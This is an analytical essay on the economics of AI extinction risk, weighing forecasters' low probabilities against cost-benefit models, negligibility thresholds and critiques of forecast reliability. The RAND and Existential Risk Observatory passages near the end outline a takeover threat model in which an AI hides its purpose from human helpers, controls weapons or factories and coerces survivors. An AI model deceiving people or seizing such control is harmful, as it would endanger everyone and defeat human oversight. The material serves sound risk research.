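Participants in the 2022 tournament answered survey questions about spending before and after the forecasting. Hadshar reports that they divided an additional $10,000 among existential risks, and then the time of 100 new researchers. In a third question, they divided $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything to avoid catastrophes.

Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share on all three questions, except that in the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI. They had put AI first on that question before the tournament.

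Hadshar suggests the forecasters considered AI underfunded at the time. Someone can think nuclear risk deserves more money in total and still give the next $10,000 to AI, because governments already spend heavily on nuclear risk. So the superforecasters did not treat AI as a low priority, even though their extinction estimate was low.

The superforecasters' preference for nuclear risk in the $50 billion question is harder to explain by expected deaths. Their forecasts of a 4% chance of nuclear catastrophe and a 0.074% chance of nuclear extinction imply at least 39 million expected deaths by 2100, compared with 46 million for AI, which is too close to tell which risk has the higher expected toll. The tournament's nuclear questions covered weapons but not power plant accidents, which its experts did not consider a plausible cause of global catastrophe, according to the Forecasting Research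 Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*.

Timing may have mattered more. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 at 0.5%, fifty times their estimate for AI, so a person with $50 billion to spend at once could reasonably start with nuclear risk.

The answers are a limited guide to budgets because people who join a tournament on existential risk may care about it more than most, and they could not choose to spend the money on malaria or road safety. Their answers about the next $10,000 also reflect funding levels in 2022. Coefficient's AI commitments alone have grown sixfold since 2024, so forecasters who considered AI neglected in 2022 might now divide the money differently.

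## What would cost-benefit analysis justify at odds below one percent?

Cost-benefit analysis can justify spending on AI safety at odds well below one percent, but only if the money removes enough of the risk. In Charles Jones's 2025 model, optimal spending is 5.3% of US GDP a year if AI has a 0.38% chance of causing extinction within a decade, and zero if the chance is 0.12%. However, the model's formula undercounts the cost of a decade of spending, and correcting this makes optimal spending zero in both cases. A $10 billion programme could still be worth its cost at either probability if it removed a few percent of the risk.

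### Consumption or safety

In the model, a typical person divides each year's income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. At the end of a period, ten years in the baseline, AI either kills everyone or the danger passes for good. Spending on safety means consuming less during those ten years in return for a better chance of living on afterwards. The best budget is the one at which the last dollar of lost consumption is worth exactly as much as the extra chance of survival it buys. Jones writes this as

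s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life,

where s is the share of income spent on safety. Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from a one percent rise in spending, and the value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. A $10 million life is worth about 180 times the average American's consumption of $56,000.

Jones's cautious guess of 0.01 for effectiveness gives the 1.8% of income mentioned earlier. In the full model, effectiveness depends on how much has already been spent:

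remaining risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)ˣ].

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, x is total spending in years of GDP, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones sets both φ and ξ at one half. Spending one year's GDP would then lower a 1% risk to 0.75%, a second year's would lower it to 0.625%, and no amount could bring it below 0.5%.

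| Assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| 0.1% risk | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1% risk, only a fifth of it removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 1% risk, a year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| 1% risk, life valued at $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |

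Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk at random from between 0% and 2% and varying the other inputs. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them and zero in 33%, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. On this basis, Jones recommends that the United States spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford GSB. But the average mostly reflects risks higher than the low estimates, because only about a fifth of the runs used a risk below 0.38%, and 6% used one below 0.12%.

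### The cut-off

Each dollar in the model removes less risk than the one before, so if the first dollar is not worth spending, none is. Jones derives a simple test for the first dollar. Spending is worthwhile only if

ξ × number of years × willingness to pay > 1,

where willingness to pay is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. A 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live will have 30 left when the danger arrives, which lowers the value of life from 180 years of consumption to 135. Discounting at 1% a year lowers it to about 120. Removing half of a 1% risk is therefore worth 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6 years of GDP, and the test gives

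0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3.

A risk a third as large, 0.33%, would just reach one. This cut-off is approximate, because the first dollars spent remove risk faster than the average dollar would if a full year's GDP were spent. Replacing ξ with the exact initial rate, −ln(1 − 0.5) = 0.69, lowers the cut-off to 0.24%.

The superforecasters' 0.38% is above both cut-offs, while the committed sceptics' 0.12% and the best reciprocal scorers' 0.088% are below both. Justified spending rises steeply above the exact cut-off, from zero at 0.24% to 2.7% of GDP at 0.3% and 5.3% at 0.38%. A difference of 0.14 percentage points between two estimates could therefore change justified spending by more than a trillion dollars a year.

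### Ten years of costs

The length of the spending program doesn't affect whether it passes the cost-benefit test, because spending 1% of GDP for ten years removes about ten times as much risk as spending it for one year and costs ten times as much. In the baseline, spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. Eliminating all of it is worth 0.6 years of GDP, so the country would pay one year's GDP for a benefit worth 0.3 years of GDP.

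The extra factor of ten comes from mixing two units. Jones measures spending as a share of a whole decade's income but values a life at 180 times that income, when the 180 refers to single years of income. With GDP per person at $86,000, spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each American about $136,000. The spending lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. The cost per death averted is about $41 million.

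Without the extra factor, the cut-off rises from 0.24% to 2.4%. By that standard, even the baseline risk of 1% justifies no spending.

This result depends on a guess, built into the model, that the first billion dollars would do barely more good than the thousandth billion. Jones's simpler calculation, with effectiveness fixed at 0.01, assumes instead that the earliest spending does far more than later spending, so the budget it justifies is never zero. If its answer is read as total spending over the decade, a 0.38% risk justifies 0.7% of one year's GDP, or about $21 billion a year. A 0.12% risk justifies about $7 billion a year. Both sums are well above the $1.9 billion that governments and philanthropists are on course to commit in 2026. No data show which assumption is closer to the truth.

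Both versions also assume that extinction is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, but Chevalier doubts that people value it that way.

### When the risk arrives

Jones's risk arrives within about ten years, but the superforecasters' 0.38% covers the period to 2100. The table compares the forecasts with the cut-offs for different periods. The ten-year figures assume that the risk between 2031 and 2050 is spread evenly.

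| Period | Superforecasters | AI experts | Cut-off, Jones's formula | Cut-off without the extra factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years (forecasts to 2030) | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.39% | 1.9% |
| 10 years (to 2036) | 0.009% | 0.34% | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| 20 years (to 2050) | 0.03% | 1.1% | 0.20% | 3.9% |

The superforecasters' estimates fall short of the threshold in every row. Even under the more generous formula, they are too low by a factor of 26 over ten years and more than six over 20. The AI experts' estimates meet that formula's threshold over ten and 20 years but not the corrected formula's. The superforecasters now expect AGI around 2047, so they might place more of the risk before 2050 than they did in 2022, but they have not published a newer extinction forecast.

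The case still fails over a longer period, because the 40-year-old in the model has less life left to lose as time passes, and none after 40 years. More than nine-tenths of the risk that superforecasters estimate comes after 2050, when many of the potential victims will be people who are now children or not yet born. The model considers only one middle-aged person's self-interest, so it gives their deaths little or no weight.

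In the 2025 talk *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones said that spending $100 billion a year, a third of a percent of US GDP, would be easy to justify. At $10 million per life, that spending would have to save 100,000 Americans over a decade, which means lowering the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points. That is about 8% of the 0.38% risk but more than three times the superforecasters' entire risk for the next ten years, so the spending could pay off only if much of its benefit came later.

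### One more generation

Jones also tried a version with modest concern for future people. It adds one future generation the size of today's population and values each member's life at twice an average American's remaining life, because a newborn has about twice as long to live. The best budget at a 1% risk then rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. In the simulations, the average budget rises from 8.1% to 18.4% of GDP, and the share of runs with no spending falls from 33% to 15%.

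The cut-off in Jones's formula falls to about 0.06%, so both 0.12% and 0.088% would justify spending if the danger came within ten years. Without the extra factor of ten, it falls only to 0.65%, and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is still too low to justify spending. Adding a second future generation would lower the cut-off to 0.37%, just below that estimate. Spending at 0.38% can therefore be justified without counting the trillions of future lives in the longtermist argument, but under Jones's assumptions about effectiveness it does require some concern for people who don't exist yet.

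### A programme with a price

Shulman and Thornley avoid assumptions about a whole year's GDP by pricing a list of specific measures. Their estimates for a decade come to about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion:

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
| --- | --- |
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other US biodefence | $176 billion |
| A network that monitors water for new pathogens | $122 billion |
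| A larger staff for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | $10 billion |

Shulman and Thornley's main calculation uses the 0.1-point cut in catastrophe risk described earlier and deliberately makes assumptions unfavourable to the programme. It values an American life at $7 million, assumes that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and discounts that benefit at 7% a year. The programme is still worth $646 billion to Americans, of which about $517 billion goes to people alive today. With a reduction of 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are more than five times the cost. If a life is also valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

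This is good evidence for spending on pandemic measures, which account for over 90% of the itemised cost. Shulman and Thornley can defend that spending without relying on a forecast of an unprecedented disaster. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost.

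The programme's overall result shows much less about AI. The calculation draws on Toby Ord's 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI over a century, about 26 times the superforecasters' extinction estimate, and doesn't show how much of the 0.1-percentage-point reduction would come from the AI measures. On the same harsh assumptions, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it saved about 2,800 American lives. That requires lowering the chance of extinction by 0.00085 percentage points, roughly a tenth of the superforecasters' 0.009% risk for the next ten years. With the $11.8 million value and 3% discounting, removing 4% of that risk would be enough. Any reduction in the much larger risk after 2036 would be an additional benefit.

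### The forecasters' odds in dollars

A forum post, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, applies Shulman and Thornley's method to forecasts from the 2022 tournament. It estimates the value of reducing a risk by 1% of its size, from 0.38% to 0.3762%, with lives valued at $7 million and discounted at 3% a year.

| AI extinction risk | Superforecasters' estimate | Value of a 1% cut to the US | Value if every life counts at the US rate |
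| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2030 | 0.0001% | $0.02 billion | $0.5 billion |
| By 2050 | 0.03% | $3.4 billion | $89 billion |
| By 2100 | 0.38% | $10.5 billion | $275 billion |

The periods overlap, so the rows should not be added. The method also assumes that every death would come at the end of the period, which discounts it as heavily as possible. Discounting reduces the value of a life lost in 2100 about tenfold. Even so, spending $10 billion on AI safety would be worthwhile for the United States alone if it removed 1% of the 0.38% risk, or 3% of a 0.12% risk with the same timing.

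Continuing to spend the current $1.9 billion a year until 2100 would cost about $56 billion in present value. The spending would have to remove about 5% of the 0.38% risk to be worth that much to Americans, but only 0.2% of it if everyone in the world counts equally. At the effectiveness assumed in Jones's baseline, it would remove about 0.16% of the risk, slightly too little to justify the cost for the world and far too little for the United States alone. Whether the spending is justified depends as much on whose lives count and how well safety work reduces the risk as on the probability of extinction.

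The post does not estimate the cost of cutting the risk by 1%. A commenter accepted that measures costing less than $1 trillion could do this, but had never seen a cost-effectiveness calculation supporting an actual grant to reduce existential risk.

### Paying to remove a small risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, estimate what share of consumption society would give up every year, forever, to eliminate the risk of an AI catastrophe. In one scenario, AI takes over the economy and speeds up growth, but has a 1% chance of killing everyone immediately and another 1% chance of doing so after 50 years. They estimate that society would give up at least 10% of its consumption to remove this risk. They associate this scenario with the estimate below 0.01% that they attribute to Yann LeCun, and conclude that current underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal".

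The two 1% risks, however, apply only after AI has taken over. Growiec and Prettner reach an overall risk of 0.01% by assuming a 50% chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives and a 1% chance that it then takes over. Society would have only a 0.5% chance of facing the danger. With 30% yearly growth after a takeover and a 3% discount rate, society would give up 25% of consumption if it knew a takeover was coming. With the same preferences, it would give up about 0.14% if it had to pay before knowing.

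Growiec and Prettner break down the superforecasters' 0.38% in the same way, into a 2% chance of a takeover and a 19% chance that the takeover ends in extinction. This breakdown is their illustration, not the forecasters'. Society would give up 94% of consumption if it knew about the takeover, and about 5% before it knew. These are still large sums, but they do not estimate how far any amount of spending would lower the risk, so the results do not show how much to spend.

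### The benefits of AI

Advanced AI could also save lives and make people richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much extinction risk would be worth accepting in return. Suppose AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a fixed extinction risk each year. Society should keep using it as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth.

A year of life for an American is worth about $250,000, or six years of consumption. If the risk is 1% a year, multiplying it by six gives 6%, which is below the 10% threshold for stopping, so society should continue. A year of life becomes worth more as people grow richer, and they should stop when it is worth ten years of consumption. At a risk of 2% a year, the product is already 12%, and they should stop immediately.

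How long society should run the AI at a 1% annual risk of extinction depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, society should run it for 40 years. Consumption then rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction reaches one in three. If the benefit declines faster, as many economists assume, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%.

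The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 averages about 0.005% a year. Growth of 10% would be worth that risk as long as a year of life was worth less than 2,000 years of consumption. On this model, people who accept the low estimates have a strong case for developing AI.

Growiec and Prettner are far more cautious. At the level of risk aversion they consider realistic, society should accept a takeover that raises growth to 30% a year only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. But their results imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. With logarithmic utility, the implied value falls to about 11 years and the acceptable risk rises to 45%. The 0.28% limit therefore depends on valuing life much more highly than US agencies do.

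Medical progress strengthens the case for AI even for cautious people. A rich person gains little from more consumption but a lot from more years to enjoy it. Jones finds that even very risk-averse people would accept a 25% chance of extinction if AI halved death rates. For someone who cares only about staying alive, dying of cancer and dying because of AI are equally bad, so a lower risk of dying of cancer can offset a higher risk of dying because of AI. At a 0.38% extinction risk, AI would have to prevent about 404,000 deaths a year to offset the expected deaths. This comparison leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent.

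Those benefits can strengthen the case for paying for safety, because people have more to lose from extinction if AI will make life longer and richer. In Jones's spending model, AI is developed regardless, and the only choice is how much to spend on making it safer. Raising the value of life from $10 million to $15 million to reflect longer, richer lives increases the model's best budget from 15.8% to 20.2% of GDP.

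In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari questions whether safety and development can be separated so neatly, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI is developed. Research into how AI systems work might cost only money, but a rule that delays a powerful model also delays any cures that would have come from it. If AI would prevent 404,000 deaths a year, a one-year delay would result in that many deaths. To offset them, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.005 percentage points, a little over 1% of the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate.

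## Can odds this small or this uncertain be treated as zero?

The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI is well above the thresholds that philosophers and regulators have suggested for ignoring a risk, so its size alone is a weak reason to dismiss it. Doubts about whether the estimate is well grounded are more serious, but an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high.

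### How small is negligible?

Multiplying probabilities by stakes can justify absurd choices. Suppose a stranger asks for a little money and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in another dimension. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the promised reward is large enough, even a minute chance of getting it makes paying the better bet. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. One solution is to set a negligibility threshold, a probability below which outcomes are treated as impossible.

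The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero in the eighteenth century, and *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) describes the thresholds that others have chosen since. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that danger. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily death risks of a 47-year-old and a 37-year-old, which he thought would worry nobody. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defends the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), uses about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands tails 51 times in a row.

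Regulators often use one in a million as the threshold for an acceptable risk. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts a lifetime cancer risk of that size from animal drug residues in food, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable. These rules concern the risk to one person from one hazard. If everyone in the world faced a one-in-a-million risk of death, the expected number of deaths would be 8,300.

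| Estimate of AI extinction | Odds | Buffon | Condorcet | One in a million | Monton |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 263 | Above | Above | Above | Above |
| 0.12% by 2100 | 1 in 833 | Above | Above | Above | Above |
| 0.01% by 2100 | 1 in 10,000 | Equal | Above | Above | Above |
| 0.0001% by 2030 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Below | Below | Equal | Above |

Nobody has a convincing argument for a particular threshold. A high one excludes dangers that most people would want to guard against. Someone with a low one, such as Monton's, would still have to pay the mugger if his promise had a 1-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true and the reward was big enough.

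### The whole risk, one year or one donation

Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 was for the risk of dying in a single day. Over a year, that daily risk adds up to 3.6%, which few people would ignore. The superforecasters' 0.38% risk by 2100 is far above the threshold in total, but it averages about 1 in 7.5 million a day, which is far below it.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* uses seatbelts as an example of the same problem. The chance of dying on one drive is tiny, but the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100. It makes more sense to make a habit of wearing a seatbelt because of the lifetime risk than to decide before each trip whether the danger is large enough to count.

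For a donor, the relevant probability might instead be the chance that the donation makes a difference. Kosonen takes from Greaves and MacAskill the assumption that $1 billion of AI safety work would remove at least 1% of the danger. If it removed 1% of the superforecasters' estimate, it would lower the chance of extinction by

0.38% × 1% = 0.0038 percentage points, or about 1 in 26,000.

A $10,000 donation is a hundred-thousandth of that sum. If its effect is proportional, it lowers the chance by about 1 in 2.6 billion.

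| What the threshold applies to | Probability | Buffon's threshold | One in a million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole risk to 2100 | 1 in 263 | Counts | Counts |
| An average year's risk | 1 in 20,500 | Ignored | Counts |
| The change from a $1 billion programme | 1 in 26,000 | Ignored | Counts |
| The change from a $10,000 donation | 1 in 2.6 billion | Ignored | Ignored |

With today's population, the $10,000 donation would save about 3.2 lives in expectation. Kosonen estimates that the same money would save 2.5 lives if it paid for mosquito nets. A donor who multiplies probabilities by lives would choose AI safety, and a donor with a one-in-a-million threshold would choose the nets. If 100,000 donors used that threshold, they would all buy nets and save 250,000 people. A single funder with the same $1 billion and the same threshold would choose AI safety and save 315,000 in expectation.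 (If $1 billion removed only 0.1% of the danger, nets would be the better choice with or without a threshold.)

Kosonen gives a starker case, in which an asteroid is approaching and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, although together they would almost certainly have stopped it. Kosonen's solution is for each person to consider what the whole group can achieve. Oddly, this means a donor's duty can depend on what strangers far away are able to do. But without a rule like this, people who use thresholds can fail to prevent a disaster they all want to avoid. A government has less reason to ignore its effect on the risk, because it decides on the whole programme.

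Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. Extinction is extremely unlikely in any particular hour, but that is no reason to ignore the risk across all hours. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that theories that ignore improbable states cannot escape this dependence. Kosonen considers a version that ranks all outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at either end, so that finer divisions make no difference. This version has other problems, and it would exclude a 0.38% risk only if the threshold were higher than any in the table.

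### The argument from consistency

Some people argue that a society that pays to prevent less likely disasters can't dismiss AI as too unlikely. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) puts the yearly chance of extinction from an asteroid or comet at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. The superforecasters' estimate for AI averages 1 in 20,500 a year, which is at least about 4,900 times higher.

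That comparison makes AI risk look too large, because asteroid programmes mostly protect against smaller, more frequent impacts. A fairer comparison is with asteroids about 1 km wide, which hit roughly once in 700,000 years and which NASA paid to find. AI extinction at 0.38% is still 34 times more likely in a given year than an impact of that size, which would probably kill far fewer people. At 0.01%, the two are about equally likely.

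A government could treat the two risks consistently by cutting its asteroid budget instead of spending more on AI, and some of that budget grew for reasons unrelated to the danger. But the asteroid programme is not obviously a mistake, since on the cautious estimate given earlier it costs about $9.4 million per life saved, less than the US government's usual limit.

A better reply is that the case for asteroid spending doesn't depend only on the probability of an impact. A survey can establish whether a particular asteroid will hit the Earth, and engineers have changed an asteroid's orbit. Someone can consistently support that work and reject AI spending because they think the AI estimate is guesswork or that nobody knows how to reduce the risk. The consistency argument therefore counters the claim that 0.38% is too small to matter, but it doesn't resolve doubts about the estimate itself.

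### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on any of these numbers. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones, because the same physics governs both. AI extinction has no comparable past cases and no accepted theory, so forecasters use their own judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero.

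A good record on other questions cannot show who is right about very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to choose a higher number. (On questions about AI progress, however, the superforecasters' errors have so far been in the other direction.)

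Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with burdensome policies that restrict people, such as limits on the open release of AI models. A government should be able to explain such a policy to the people who lose by it, and a forecaster's guess of 0.38% is a poor explanation. They accept that forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers. Their argument is also weaker against a research grant, which costs taxpayers money but does not stop anyone from using a technology.

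Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* links the case for treating small probabilities as zero to how weak the evidence for them is. Ignoring a small chance is hard to justify when the chance is known exactly, as in a fair lottery, but easier when the evidence is too coarse to distinguish it from zero. Rethink Priorities concedes that rounding down can still be reckless when acting on a false alarm would waste some money but ignoring a real risk would leave a catastrophe unprevented.

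### Much lower odds from history

Odds estimated from past death rates can be far lower than those of the superforecasters. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, Vasco Grilo fitted statistical curves to estimates of deaths in conflicts from 1400 to 2000, then extended them to estimate the chance of a conflict killing everyone. A curve based on the 32 deadliest years gives a yearly chance of about 1 in 110 billion. Grilo argues that only extraordinary evidence could raise this enough to give a conflict involving AI, engineered diseases or nuclear weapons a decent chance of causing extinction.

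The result depends heavily on the choice of data and curve. Using nearly half of the years instead of the worst 32 raises the chance roughly 14 million times, to about 1 in 8,000 a year. Of the 111 types of curve that Grilo tried, some gave more than 5% a year, which is clearly too high, because at that rate humanity would almost certainly have died out before 2000. The early data are also doubtful. Grilo assumed that the records for 1400 include only 4% of the actual deaths. That assumption is based on an estimate that Peter Brecke, who compiled the records, called little better than a wild guess.

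We could learn little about AI even from perfect records of past wars. The people who fought those wars needed food, allies and somewhere to live afterwards, while an AI might not need any humans left alive. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies here too, since a record without similar cases supports a very low estimate no better than a high one.

### Testing scenarios instead of guessing odds

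Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, also doubted that probability forecasts were useful for policy. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes their method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). They instead hypothesised that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

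An AI probably could not cause human extinction with nuclear weapons alone. Even if it launched all of the more than 12,000 existing warheads, some people would survive the explosions, fallout and cold that followed. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team also found that a few hundred million tonnes of certain industrial greenhouse gases, far more powerful than carbon dioxide, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

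In every scenario, the AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control the necessary weapons or factories, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep running after society collapsed. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely difficult to cause and could not happen by accident, but that someone might build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

This method gives governments something to watch for, such as an AI that can maintain its own power supply and computers without people, but it does not produce an expected death toll. The results also support measures that are useful whether or not AI is dangerous, including better disease surveillance and limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases. Vermeer favours AI safety research but opposes halting AI development, because people would lose its benefits.

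Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI which had permanently taken control would not need to kill everyone quickly. It could force some people to kill others and take as long as it needed to find the survivors. If so, remote communities would be less protected by being hard to reach than the RAND team assumed, and most of the safety would have to come from preventing the takeover.

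### Uncertainty in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom's observation that the chance of error in a risk assessment is itself part of the risk. For very low estimates, this usually raises the total. Suppose a model puts the chance of extinction at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the true risk is 1%. The overall risk is then

99% × 0.0001% + 1% × 1% ≈ 0.01%,

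about a hundred times the model's answer. An error in the other direction could lower the total by one in a million at most.

The same happens when someone averages over rival estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Suppose a sceptic gives 90% weight to an estimate of 0.01%, 9% to the superforecasters' estimate and 1% to an estimate of 10%.

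| Estimate | Weight | Contribution to the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 90% | 0.009% |
| 0.38% | 9% | 0.034% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.100% |
| **Average** | | **0.143%** |

The average is 14 times the estimate the sceptic thinks is probably right, and implies about 12 million expected deaths instead of 830,000. To bring the average back down to about 0.01%, the sceptic would have to give the higher estimates almost no weight.

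But 70% of the average comes from an estimate that the sceptic gives only a 1-in-100 chance of being right. If the sceptic lowers that chance to 1 in 1,000 and shifts the difference to the lowest estimate, the average drops to 0.053%. The weights are guesses too, and Axios notes that a researcher's 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor add that averaging does not help if most forecasters share the same biases.

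Bates warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages can mislead when the possible values differ by several orders of magnitude, because the average can be far above the risk in the world people probably live in. This matters for judging the most likely situation, but the average is still the right figure for expected deaths. Although the calculation doesn't make 0.143% reliable, it shows that uncertainty is a poor reason to treat the risk as zero.

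### Everyone at once

A 0.38% risk of extinction by 2100 implies about 31.5 million expected deaths, the same number as if 404,000 people were certain to die each year until then. Someone who cares only about staying alive might see little difference between the two, since each adds about 1 in 20,500 to the yearly risk of death, but the extinction risk will most likely kill nobody.

There are good reasons to consider everyone dying at once worse than the same number of deaths spread over time. When people die at different times, others raise their children, finish their work and remember them. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, describe having descendants as a partial hedge against one's own death, and extinction removes that hedge. However, extinction would avoid the grief that separate deaths cause families every year, because nobody would survive to grieve. Anyone who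 values future generations also has to count the lives extinction would prevent. The loss of a shared history and of every project people hoped would outlive them is a further reason to fear it.

An expected death toll counts each death the same, whether it happens alone or with many others. The committee that advised US nuclear regulators proposed giving extra weight to deaths that happen together, by raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2. If the same rule applied to extinction, each of 8.3 billion deaths would count about 96 times, and a 0.38% risk would be as bad as 3 billion separate deaths. The committee meant the rule for reactor accidents, and nobody has shown that it makes sense for the whole of humanity.

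### The "paradox of doom"

Growiec and Prettner also argue that the risk of extinction can make people less willing to prevent it. People who may not live to enjoy a future benefit have a reason to spend now. If m is a person's yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes and M is the yearly chance of extinction, a purely selfish person gives next year's wellbeing a weight of

(1 − m) × (1 − M).

A family of constant size that cares equally about its descendants can ignore m, the risk of an individual death, because a new member replaces each one who dies. It can't ignore M, the risk of extinction, so it gives the future a weight of 1 − M. If people come to think extinction is more likely, they become more impatient, and long-term investments look less attractive, including those that would help prevent extinction. Growiec and Prettner offer this as one explanation for low spending on catastrophic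 risks. They make an exception for a measure that people believe will work, since it would lower M and make people more patient again.

That exception covers most of the spending that matters here, because nobody should pay for a safety programme they expect to fail. The model also omits an opposing effect by treating M as fixed and not letting people choose how much to spend on lowering it. In Jones's model, where they can, a higher risk usually justifies more spending, because removing a given share of a larger risk saves more lives.

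At low estimates, the extra impatience is tiny. With a 0.38% risk spread evenly to 2100, a benefit 50 years from now keeps 99.8% of its weight. With a 10% risk every decade, it keeps only 59%. The paradox is therefore a much bigger problem for people who share Hubinger's estimate than for those who accept the superforecasters'.
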